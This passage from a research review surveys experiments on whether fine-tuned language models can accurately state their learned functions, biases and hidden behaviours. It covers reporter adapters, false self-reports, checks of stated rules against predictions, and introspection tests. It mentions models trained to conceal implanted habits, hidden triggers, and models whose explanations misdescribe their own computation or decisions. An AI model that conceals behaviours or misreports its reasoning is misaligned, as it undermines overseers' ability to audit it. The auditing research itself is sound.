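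The model may have learned 52 separate habits and no general aim, in which case it had nothing more to report. But it also showed a habit it wasn't trained on, which counts against this, because something it learned from the rest of its training must have led to that habit. Another possible explanation is the adapter's training, which rewarded descriptions of one behavior per model and so gave the adapter no practice at explaining several behaviors by a common cause. The model's training in concealment may also have affected the aim more than the individual habits.

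To separate these explanations, researchers could take copies that each have several habits and one known aim, and train an adapter to make them report the aim. If the adapter then failed to make new copies report their aims, even though they clearly acted on them in new situations, lack of practice would be a less likely cause.

### Long instructions

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, found a similar limit when they tried to recover whole documents. Their documents were "skills", sets of instructions that tell a model how to handle a kind of task, such as reviewing code. They trained a small writer adapter to work on top of another adapter and write out the instructions it contained.

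The writer recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions when the other adapter's training had stored the document. It recovered 1% to 2% from adapters that had learned only from answers shaped by the document, less than when Swadha and colleagues attached an adapter for an unrelated skill. Yet the answer-trained adapters had learned much of the skill, giving the model 47% to 58% of the improvement it got from having the original document in its prompt. The documents the writer produced from them gave essentially no improvement.

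Goel, Shenoy and their colleagues also made most of their copies by training on answers shaped by an unseen instruction. Their reporters often succeeded, but they had to report only one topic, headline or habit, while a skill contains many separate instructions. Training data also matters, and the writer had learned only from adapters that stored their documents. When Swadha and colleagues trained a writer on behavioral adapters, it still recovered only about 7%, but it had just 45 adapters to learn from and memorized them.

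### False reports by trained reporters

Training a model to report its behaviors also trains it to report behaviors it doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to the original Llama model, which had none of the implanted behaviors, many of the reports described behaviors from the adapter's training set. The preference stage evidently did not fix this. A high rate of correct descriptions does not rule out false reports, because it measures only how often the adapter correctly describes a behavior the model has.

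The mix of training examples also affects what an adapter reports. On the benchmark's models with harmful behaviors, adding benign roles to the adapter's training set reduced the share of correct reports from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, even though the models under test had not changed. The team suspects that training on so many harmless copies made the adapter less likely to report harm.

Some reports about an original model are accurate. In another experiment, the team started from a benchmark model that already had a hidden behavior and trained an adapter on copies of it, but never trained the adapter to report that behavior. They did this for two behaviors, which the models had never described when asked directly. With the adapter, the models described them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning added the same behaviors after the adapter was trained.

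A developer who doesn't know the answer would have to find these few true reports among many false ones. Asking about a specific behavior helps somewhat. When the team added yes-or-no questions to the training, the adapter judged whether a given description was right with more than 90% accuracy. But the developer needs a description to test, so the task is closer to multiple choice than to an open question. LoRAcles, which take the weights as input, also tend to invent behaviors, and they report only the most salient changes.

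### Side effects nobody intended

Fine-tuning can cause worrying behavior that nobody intended. For instance, training a model on ordinary customer-service conversations can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report side effects like this.

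The researchers downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They gave each one 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. A language model scored how fully each response complied with the request, on a scale of 1 to 5. The change in a category is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original's, so a positive number means the model became riskier.

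The correct answers in this training came from measured behavior, so these adapters, unlike those that Goel's and Shenoy's teams trained, learned to report what a model does rather than what someone intended it to do.

Yoshida and colleagues also changed the adapter. At a given layer, an ordinary one receives the layer's input x and adds its own output to the layer's. It does not receive the change that fine-tuning makes at that layer as a separate input. Their "delta-aware" adapter does, and the layer's output becomes

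h = h₀ + B[A₀ LN(h₀) ; A₁ LN(Δh)].

Here h₀ is the output of the original weights, and Δh is what the fine-tuning adapter would add to it. LN rescales each list of numbers to a standard range, A₀ and A₁ compress them, and the semicolon joins the compressed lists end to end. B turns the joined list into an addition to h₀. Training adjusts B, A₀, A₁ and the rescaling. Keeping h₀ and Δh separate seems to matter, because performance fell sharply when the team added them together first.

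The main test question was whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, and by how much. The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over both models and several measures of correct classification.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
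| Always giving the most common answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

Both adapters did far better than asking the models directly, but their margins over simpler methods were small. With new models and new categories, the delta-aware adapter got the direction of the change right 56.3% of the time for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer, without using the model at all, would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%.

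The classifier also beat both adapters on familiar models with new categories. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could match models' self-reports in the experiments they examined. A correct answer of "safer" or "riskier" is therefore weak evidence that a model has a special ability to examine itself.

Unlike a classifier, an adapter can describe a change in sentences. Yoshida and colleagues had the models write reports on how their responses had changed and compared them with ten reference reports on the same change. Both adapters did much better than the unaided models, and the delta-aware one did best throughout. The language model GPT-5.6 Luna both wrote the reference reports and judged the results, so the scores may partly reflect how closely the adapters imitated its reports.

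The team also tested whether the delta-aware adapter's answers depended on what fine-tuning had changed. They took ten pairs of models in which one had become safer and the other riskier, and replaced one model's fine-tuning contribution with the other's. With the delta-aware adapter, this swap moved the answer towards the other model's correct answer. With the ordinary adapter, the effect was weaker and sometimes in the wrong direction. Both models in every pair had originally been answered correctly, so the test shows how the adapter succeeds but not why it often fails.

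### Mathematical functions

Nobody appears to have tested one of these adapters on a mathematical function. The nearest cases are the 98 copies that Shenoy and colleagues trained to follow a simple rule for choosing. The training problems contained randomly drawn numbers, and the team rewrote the answers to remove any explicit mention of the rule, so each copy had to learn it from examples, as in the function experiment. But a rule like "always buy the cheapest" only requires comparing options, not finding a constant or writing a formula.

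Swadha and colleagues tested an arithmetic rule for calculating fees, but used an AI agent rather than a trained reporter. The agent ran the original and fine-tuned models and wrote instructions based on the differences. The original model scored 0.467 on the task with these instructions and 0.394 with instructions written from an unrelated adapter. This difference is too small to rule out chance.

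A direct test would be to fine-tune several hundred copies of a model, each on number pairs from one function, and train an adapter to make each copy define its own function. This might still work despite the failure to report three-digit triggers, because a trigger only determines when a behavior appears, while the constant in x + 883 affects every output. GPT-3.5 could also sometimes state that constant with no training in reporting.

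A bigger concern would be false reports. An adapter trained only on functions of the form ax + b might report one for a copy that learned x², just as Shenoy and colleagues' adapter attributed familiar quirks to a model that had none. The test would therefore need to include kinds of function absent from the adapter's training. The correct answers should also describe the function each copy learned rather than the target function.

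## How stated answers go wrong and how to check them

A model that gives the wrong definition may have learned the wrong function, or it may have learned the right one and described it badly. Better training data might fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Definitions are usually scored by comparing them with the target function, which doesn't show which problem occurred.

### When the model learns the wrong thing

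The models in the coin task learned biases that were much too strong. When a coin landed heads 80% of the time in the training data, the models gave heads an average probability of about 0.97. For a 70% coin, they gave about 0.82. They similarly exaggerated the bias of coins that favored tails.

This is odd, because training should push a model towards the true rate. The loss on each flip is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. For an 80% coin, a model that gives heads a probability of q has an average loss of

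−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The lowest possible loss is 0.50, at q = 0.8. At q = 0.97 the loss is 0.73, worse than the 0.69 the model would get by treating the coin as fair. *Connecting the Dots* does not establish the cause. One suggestion is that the models' earlier training on human feedback, which tends to make outputs less varied, had a similar effect here. Another is that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does something undisclosed that usually helps.

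Because the models' predictions exaggerate the coins' biases, a model that learned from a 70% coin and answers "80 heads out of 100" is wrong about the coin but nearly right about its own predictions. The team therefore rescored the reports against the learned biases. The multiple-choice scores stayed the same, probably because the same option still counted as correct for each coin. When the models had to write the probability in code, the new scores were lower for GPT-3.5 and higher for GPT-4, so the rescoring did not show whether the errors came from poor learning or poor reporting.

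Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, got a clearer answer from a similar task. They fine-tuned a model to write sequences of flips for 100 named coins, and for half of the coins the training data also stated the bias. The model's own flips had roughly the right proportions of heads, but its reports were useless for 40 coins whose biases the data never stated, so the reporting was at fault. R², which is 1 for perfect reports and negative if giving the average bias for every coin would be more accurate, was −0.23 against the model's own flips and −0.40 against the true biases.

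Pres and colleagues then used the comparison itself as a training signal. The model states a bias b and, in a separate prompt, writes a sequence with h heads and t tails. Its reward is

h ln b + t ln(1 − b),

which is highest when b equals the share of heads in the sequence. Nobody has to supply the true bias. For the 40 coins, R² rose to 0.65 against the model's own flips and 0.60 against the true biases. The team had kept another ten coins out of this stage, and for those, R² against the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true biases of the other 90 coins directly scored 0.62.

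### When the statement misses what the model learned

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models could usually define the function x − 1 but almost never x + 5, although the two look equally easy. For x + 5, they often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. They had evidently linked the function's codename to adding a small number but could not state which number.

If the models predicted x + 5 accurately, these definitions must also have missed the learned function. The functions x + 2 and x + 5 differ at every input, so if a model predicts x + 5 correctly on 95% of inputs, the definition x + 2 can match its predictions on at most the other 5%. More generally, if D is the share of inputs on which two functions differ, then

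D(stated, learned) ≥ D(stated, target) − D(learned, target).

The team has no firm explanation for the contrast between the two functions. The possible causes it mentions are the pretraining data, the way the model splits text into tokens, and interference from the other functions in the same fine-tune. Researchers could test for interference by changing the other 18 functions. The fine-tuning method can also create a gap of this kind. The all-layer adapters that Wang and colleagues trained left Gemma almost unable to describe its function.

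### When prior knowledge overrules the evidence

The team also tried Ankara, the capital of Turkey, as a hidden city. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Those distances do not fit Istanbul, which is about 350 km from Ankara. For example, a town 50 km from Ankara is at least 300 km from Istanbul.

The error fits GPT-3.5's bias toward famous cities, since Istanbul is much better known than Ankara. The model had the same trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Lack of precision does not explain the error, because the models could tell London from Paris, which are both famous and almost exactly as far apart as Istanbul and Ankara.

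The team's success rates for naming a city come only from famous cities, so they apply only to places the model was already inclined to name. This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to learn something new from a model, because the model's prior knowledge would suppress surprising answers.

The team doesn't say whether these models predicted distances from Ankara or from Istanbul. If they used Istanbul, then "Istanbul" was an accurate report of what they had wrongly learned. Asking the models for distances to towns near each city would show which one they used.

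### Accidents of wording

For some codenames, the model replied with text such as "<function pyalvt at 0x1055e2588>", which Python prints when a program displays a function instead of calling it. The team suspects that names beginning with "py" lead the model to misread the question. Only about one in 676 random six-letter strings begins that way, so such names cannot explain why x + 5 failed across ten fine-tunes. Other names could have similar effects that are harder to spot.

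The phrasing of the question matters too. The team tried several ways of asking for a coin's bias, such as requesting the probability of heads or the number of heads in 100 flips, and settled on asking for Python code, which seemed to work slightly better. In Mixture of Functions, the models did worse at giving the largest or smallest possible output when the prompt contained more than one example input. Picking the best wording after seeing the results inflates the score somewhat. To avoid this, researchers could choose the wording on one set of functions and report results on another.

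Multiple choice can also hide a difference that a free answer would reveal. When the options were in plain language, the correct one for ⌊x/3⌋ was "Integer division by 3", which is ambiguous about rounding. Integer division rounds down in Python but toward zero in C and Java, so a model could pick the correct option while following either rule.

### Checking a statement against predictions

In *Connecting the Dots*, the team ran each free-form definition as code but compared its outputs with the target function. Comparing them with the model's own predictions would test whether the model describes what it learned. A full check could go as follows:

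1. Keep some inputs out of the training data. The main function experiment did not do this.
2. After fine-tuning, ask for the definition several times in different words, and save each answer as code.
3. In separate prompts, have the model predict outputs for the withheld inputs and for inputs outside the training range. Sample several predictions for each input and take the most common one. For a coin, record the probability instead.
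4. Run each definition on the same inputs and count how often it matches the predictions.
5. If the target is known, compare it with both the definition and the predictions.
6. Repeat with other codenames and new fine-tunes, changing one thing at a time.

The count in step 4 needs a baseline, because two different functions can agree on some inputs by chance. A definition that always returns 0 matches x mod 2 on half of all integers. As with the shuffled codenames, one can get a baseline by running the definitions the model gave for other functions and counting how often their outputs match this function's.

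Step 6 matters because a single fine-tune may be unrepresentative. In the function experiment, both the codenames and the training data changed between fine-tunes, so a difference between two fine-tunes could come from either.

The number of inputs needed depends on the errors one wants to catch. If a definition matches the predictions on all n randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of the range, or 3% for 100 inputs. But failures on even a small share of the range can matter. "At least 3" and "greater than 3" differ only at 3, and 100 random draws from the 198 training inputs would miss 3 about 60% of the time. A check should therefore also include inputs on which the stated definition and its closest rivals differ.

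The same procedure can pick the best of several answers. If a model gives five different definitions, a researcher can keep the one that matches the model's predictions most often. This could help with a function like x − 1, which the model often defines correctly, but not with x + 5, which it hardly ever does.

### A worked example with rounding

Suppose the target is ⌊n/3⌋, written in Python as n // 3. A model might state int(n / 3), which rounds toward zero rather than down.

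| n | n/3 | n // 3 (rounds down) | int(n / 3) (rounds toward zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −7 | −2.33 | −3 | −2 |

A check that used only positive inputs would pass both definitions, but the training data can distinguish them. In the earlier program, ⌊x/4⌋ turns −75 into −19, whereas rounding toward zero would give −18.

Suppose the target function is n // 3 and the model states int(n / 3). If it predicts −3 for n = −7, it has learned the target at this input but described it wrongly. If it predicts −2, it has described its behavior accurately but learned the target wrongly. The worst case for an auditor is a model that states n // 3 but predicts −2, because it would get full marks on the usual score while misdescribing its own behavior.

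The two definitions differ on 66 of the 198 training inputs, the negative numbers that are not multiples of 3, so ten random inputs would almost always reveal the difference. A single input outside the training range may not reveal it. Both definitions give −100 for n = −300, but for n = −301 they give −101 and −100.

### What the check cannot settle

No finite number of inputs can show that two functions agree everywhere. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, make this point with an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might have been using "quus", an operation that gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

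A definition such as n + 14 applies to every integer, but a checker can test only some of them, and the model may behave differently on the rest. Barman and colleagues found that models could add almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on but failed abruptly on longer numbers. A checker should therefore report the tested range along with the result, for instance that the definition matched the model's predictions from −199 to 199.

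The check is also weaker when nobody knows the target. It can still reveal that a model misdescribes its own predictions, but it can't detect an error that the statement and the predictions share. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.97 and reports 0.97 would pass even if the coin's actual probability were different, as would a model that names Istanbul and predicts distances from Istanbul when the correct city is another one. Testing a model's answer about a poorly understood process would still require new measurements of that process.

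Some statements cannot be run. In a second experiment, Pres and colleagues had models write rules for when they would refuse a request, and a panel of language-model judges decided whether the replies followed the rules. Early versions of the training often produced the rule "be safe" for every situation, which fits almost any behavior. The test cases also have to include some where the rule applies and some where it does not. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that there were too few refusals to test its rules about refusing. The team also expects the method to miss rare behaviors, because it cannot check any that do not appear in the sampled cases.

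One can still test a statement in words by whether it helps someone predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models and their explanations of ordinary decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models predicted the decision in a similar case, with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from a₀ to a₁, the score is

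(a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀),

the share of the original errors that the explanation removes. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car stay on course and kill four men instead of four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

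The predictors in such tests are usually language models, which can bypass the explanation, according to the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). The choice of predictor can also change the result. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to explain themselves gave explanations that helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Running a definition as code avoids both problems, so it is the better test when possible.

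### Rules learned from the prompt

Models also predict better than they explain when the examples are in the prompt. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, gave models five examples of a rule for changing lists, such as [A, B, C] → [B + C, B + C, C]. For lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time but got a new case right 68% of the time. The models did better when one of the examples was close to the new case. For instance, seeing that [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7] helps a model with [3, 4, 7] even if it hasn't worked out the rule. This is another reason to test a stated function far from the training examples.

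Five examples may fit several rules, though, so a "wrong" rule could be a reasonable reading of the evidence. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) removed this ambiguity by giving models 100 or 200 examples, enough that only one rule of the permitted kinds fit. Each example had seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high, and the rule depended on at most three or four of them.

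Four open models, released in 2024 and early 2025, predicted new cases with 67% to 83% accuracy. Their stated rules were only 50% to 63% accurate on the same cases, where guessing would give 50%. The rules gave the wrong answer on 32% to 39% of the cases the models had predicted correctly. The models had all the examples in front of them, so forgetting cannot explain the failure. Their usual mistake was including too many attributes, and on average they listed nearly all of them as relevant.

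Training closed the gap between stating rules and predicting new cases, but only when it covered both tasks. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model that initially could not state any of the rules and predicted new cases with 64% accuracy. Training it only to state rules raised the share it stated correctly to 96% but reduced its predictions to chance. Training it on both tasks raised its accuracy to 97% for stating rules and 98% for predictions, and the improvement carried over to kinds of rules that were not in the training data.

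A model can also describe a structure that it cannot use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models a long sequence in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The models then saw examples of a move, such as two steps down, and had to apply it to another word. Open models mostly failed, even though their internal activations had come to mirror the grid.

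GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which could reason in writing, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Even so, the Gemini models could usually identify the kind of grid the walk came from, such as a 4-by-4 grid. The grading was lenient, since an answer could count as correct without giving the position of any word. When the prompt gave every word's position, the Gemini models applied the move almost perfectly, so the move itself was not the difficulty. The answer "a 4-by-4 grid" is true but too coarse to predict any particular answer, so it can't be checked by testing its predictions.

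The closest recent work on numerical functions learned from examples in a prompt measures models' predictions but does not ask them to state the function. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3 models up to 49 noisy input-output pairs. With enough pairs, the models' errors often approached those of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that was given the type of function in advance. The researchers also calculated how likely the models' predictions would be under different families of functions, and found that jagged functions explained the predictions better than smooth ones.

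A checker could compare a stated function with alternatives in the same way, but the method can mislead. When Akata and colleagues applied it to predictions from a regression built for smooth functions, it still favored jagged functions. A checker could test for this problem by first trying the comparison on predictions from a known function.

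## Whether a correct statement shows how the model computes

A correct definition specifies the output for each input, but not how the model computes it. A network could triple a number by multiplying it by 3, adding three copies of it together, or looking up the answer in a table, all with the same result. Treutlein and colleagues rightly accepted both "n + n + n" and "n * 3" as definitions of 3x, because they were testing a claim about the mapping. Comparing a definition with the model's own predictions also tests a claim about the mapping, and can't show which steps the model used.

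For many purposes, it is enough to know which output the model gives for each input. The steps it uses matter for predicting where it will fail. A network that adds by carrying digits could in principle handle numbers of any length, while one that relies on a table fails on sums the table doesn't contain.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest case of a model misdescribing its own steps comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of it from "features", units that often respond to something a person can name, and traced which features influenced which others. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running side by side:

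- **Rough size.** A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feeds a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The two paths give the answer only when combined. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. If the last digit is right and the rough sum is off by less than 5, the closest number with that last digit is always the correct answer.

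This method never carries a digit. In the school method, carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 makes the answer 95 instead of 85. This method uses the rough sum to choose between 85 and 95.

The team then asked the model how it had got 95. Its reply described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. When the team traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

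The reply is partly right, since the model does handle 6 and 9 separately, but it appears to have made up the carrying. Carrying is a valid way to add, so checking the model's sums could not expose the error.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through changes to its weights that improve its answers. The method it describes therefore need not be the one it uses.

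The tracing gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The copy also captures only part of the original model, so the original might also carry digits somewhere they could not see. But they confirmed in the original model that the last-digit features affect its output. The features for 6 plus 9 also respond to some journal citations, where the model has to add volume 36 to 1959 to get the year 1995. When the team replaced these features with the ones for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

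Other networks add in other ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add by rotating it, much as one adds hours on a clock face. A helix turns as it rises, so it can represent both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle. Claude's method may be related. Some small transformers trained on addition do carry digits, so Claude's explanation would have been true of them.

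GPT-3.5's definition "x + 14" doesn't describe any steps, so it is not false in this way. But the model's errors suggest that the steps matter. A researcher on the function experiment plotted the models' predictions outside the training range and thought the mistakes often looked like noise or slips in calculation rather than a wrong multiplier. For 1.75x, the predictions fit the true function much better than they fit the model's own definitions. A model could therefore have roughly the right rule but apply it unreliably, and its definition would not show this.

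### Accurate reports without looking inward

A model could report its preferences accurately without examining itself. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether their models introspected. They acknowledge that the fine-tuning that gave the models their preferences may, as a side effect, also have made them more likely to describe those preferences correctly. For example, training that associates Macbeth with small condos could make the model more likely both to choose a small condo for him and to say that he wants one, without either depending on the other.

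*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) says a model knows a fact about itself by introspection only if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. By this definition, a model that states x + 14 after training on number pairs is not introspecting, because the pairs imply the answer. The paper itself distinguishes introspection from out-of-context reasoning, because out-of-context reasoning yields facts that follow from the training data.

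To show introspection, a fine-tuned model would have to report something that its training data does not imply. The model trained on 1.75x could do this by stating that its predictions go wrong below −100. The models that chose condos would have to report their learned weights correctly where these differ from the target weights. One could use the existing data to test whether reported weights still correlate with learned weights when the target weights are held fixed.

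### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues tested for introspection by having models predict their own behavior. They might ask a model what the second letter of its response would be if it completed "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model must answer without writing the completion first.

Researchers fine-tuned a model on 30,000 questions about itself, then fine-tuned a second model on the same kind of data about the first. If the first model's answers about itself rely only on the training examples, the second should predict the first model's behavior about as accurately. They tested both models on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data.

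| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in capability alone cannot explain the result. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% with more training data.

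In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not train it on any predictions about its new behavior. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

The ability was narrow. Before the training, the models did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they could not predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

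Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To answer the question about Mount Fuji, a model may work out internally what it would write and then find the second letter. This would explain why long responses are so hard to predict, because a model can't compose a whole review before writing its first word.

Plunkett and colleagues object that the self-prediction test covers only a model's outputs, not the operations that produce them. A model that computes 95 internally can correctly predict that its answer would be odd, but this requires no knowledge of the rough sum or the last-digit path. Even perfect self-prediction would show only knowledge of the model's input-output mapping.

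### A negative result

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for self-knowledge in 21 open models that they did not fine-tune. They chose grammar because they could measure a model's preferences directly. For two sentences S₁ and S₂ that differ only slightly, the preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives a sentence. They also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly its answer favored one over the other. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should match its own preferences better than those of a very similar model.

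They found no such advantage. The correlation between a model's answers and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25, and its answers matched the preferences of models trained from a different random start about as well as they matched its own. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result.

Song and colleagues argue that the earlier result may reflect differences between models. Llama and GPT-4o were trained differently, so each may have trouble predicting the other even if neither can introspect. A near copy of Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself.

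Their main statistical test has a weakness, however. It checks whether a model's answers match its own preferences more closely than the general trend among similar models would predict. If a model's answers reproduced its preferences perfectly, their correlation with another model's preferences would equal the similarity between the two models. The model's match with itself would then fall exactly on the trend, and the test would detect no introspection. The low correlations between models' answers and their own preferences are stronger evidence against introspection, because perfect introspection would raise them to 1.

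The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found little self-knowledge in models that had not practiced, but they differ over what the gains from practice mean. Training a near copy of Llama on Llama's behavior would help settle this, but not completely, because a copy that did as well as Llama might be simulating itself and getting nearly the same answers.

Song and colleagues note that larger or closed models might do better, and there is now some evidence that they do. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond, without explicit training for it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), however, describes a model that could identify the sampling temperature at which it had written a sentence, but another model could infer it just as well from the same prompt and text, so this apparent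 self-knowledge did not require privileged access. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the overall evidence is mixed.

### Noticing an injected concept

Comparing a model's statements with its behavior can't show whether the statements depend on its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed that state directly with steering vectors for single words such as "dust" or "poetry". Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought, added a vector on some trials, and asked whether the model detected a thought and what it was about.

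An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from seeing the word in its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors also did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

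Lindsey counts a model's accurate description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if the description depends causally on that state and the model did not get it by reading its own output. The model must also represent the state internally, beyond having a tendency to say a certain word. Lindsey did not demonstrate this last condition directly. The experiment does show the causal link, but only for the model's detection of the state and the word it names. The model's added remark that a thought feels "overly intense" may be made up.

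Later studies suggest that the ability is real but limited. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The models could apparently tell that something was unusual, then guessed what it was.

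*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this detection to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which is consistent with the model's frequent wrong guesses about what the concept is.

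Singh and colleagues question whether the models specifically detect changes to their activations. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When given a choice between a manipulated prompt and an injected thought, the models could not reliably tell the two apart. They may therefore be detecting anything unusual, whatever its source.

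An injected disturbance may also be easy to detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing, but a simple classifier that read the model's activations reached 99.1%. The classifier reached 37.2% even before pretraining, when the network's weights were random. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so the model's success need not mean that it has broader access to its own computation, though the study did not establish that the model uses this trace.

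Detecting that one sentence was disturbed requires much less than describing an algorithm. To explain how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to report several intermediate results and how they combined.

### What the definitions revealed to readers

In the discussion under Treutlein and colleagues' forum post, readers disagreed about what the function experiment revealed. One was struck that the model could write the function down even though fine-tuning had trained it only to predict outputs. The reader took this to mean that the model represents the function's components in a form it can put into words, which had not been obvious in advance. The wrong answers for x + 5, such as x + 2, fit this view, since a model that represents the operation and the number separately might get only the number wrong.

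The commenter who thought that fine-tuning only connects a codename to an existing concept found the result unsurprising. In this view, the model also learned during pretraining to put a function such as x − 176 into words, because this helps it predict code and math homework. At first, the codename activates the concept only slightly, as it does countless others. Each step of fine-tuning then strengthens the connection, because a stronger connection improves the model's predictions. Once the connection is strong, the model can define the function without learning anything else.

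The best evidence for the commenter's view came later, when Wang and colleagues trained only one vector and got Gemma to describe the function 3x + 2.

The two views are partly compatible, since the existing concept of x − 176 could consist of "subtract" and "176". They differ on whether a model can state a computation it built during fine-tuning, or only one it could already represent.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by using functions that the original model cannot calculate in one step, even with the formula in its prompt, perhaps the remainder when ⌊(7x + 5)/3⌋ is divided by 11. Researchers would fine-tune the model on number pairs until it predicted the outputs for new inputs well. A new connection to an existing concept could not explain this success by itself, because the model had no working computation to connect to. If the model could then state the formula,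 it would have described a computation it had newly built. If it could state only simpler functions trained in the same way, the commenter's explanation would be more plausible.

Another experiment could test whether the model represents a function by its parts. Researchers would subtract the model's activations for 3x + 2 from those for 3x + 7, then add the difference to its activations for 5x + 2. If the model stores the constant separately and uses it both to state the function and to predict its values, the stated definition should change to 5x + 7 and the predictions should rise by 5. If only the stated definition changed, the model's statements would depend on something that its predictions do not use. Because very different vectors can have the same effect, the experiment would probably work best in later layers, where their effects may have converged.

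Even if both changed together, the experiment would show only that the model uses a multiplier and a constant. The model could still multiply and add by a method that differs from its own explanation as much as Claude's did.
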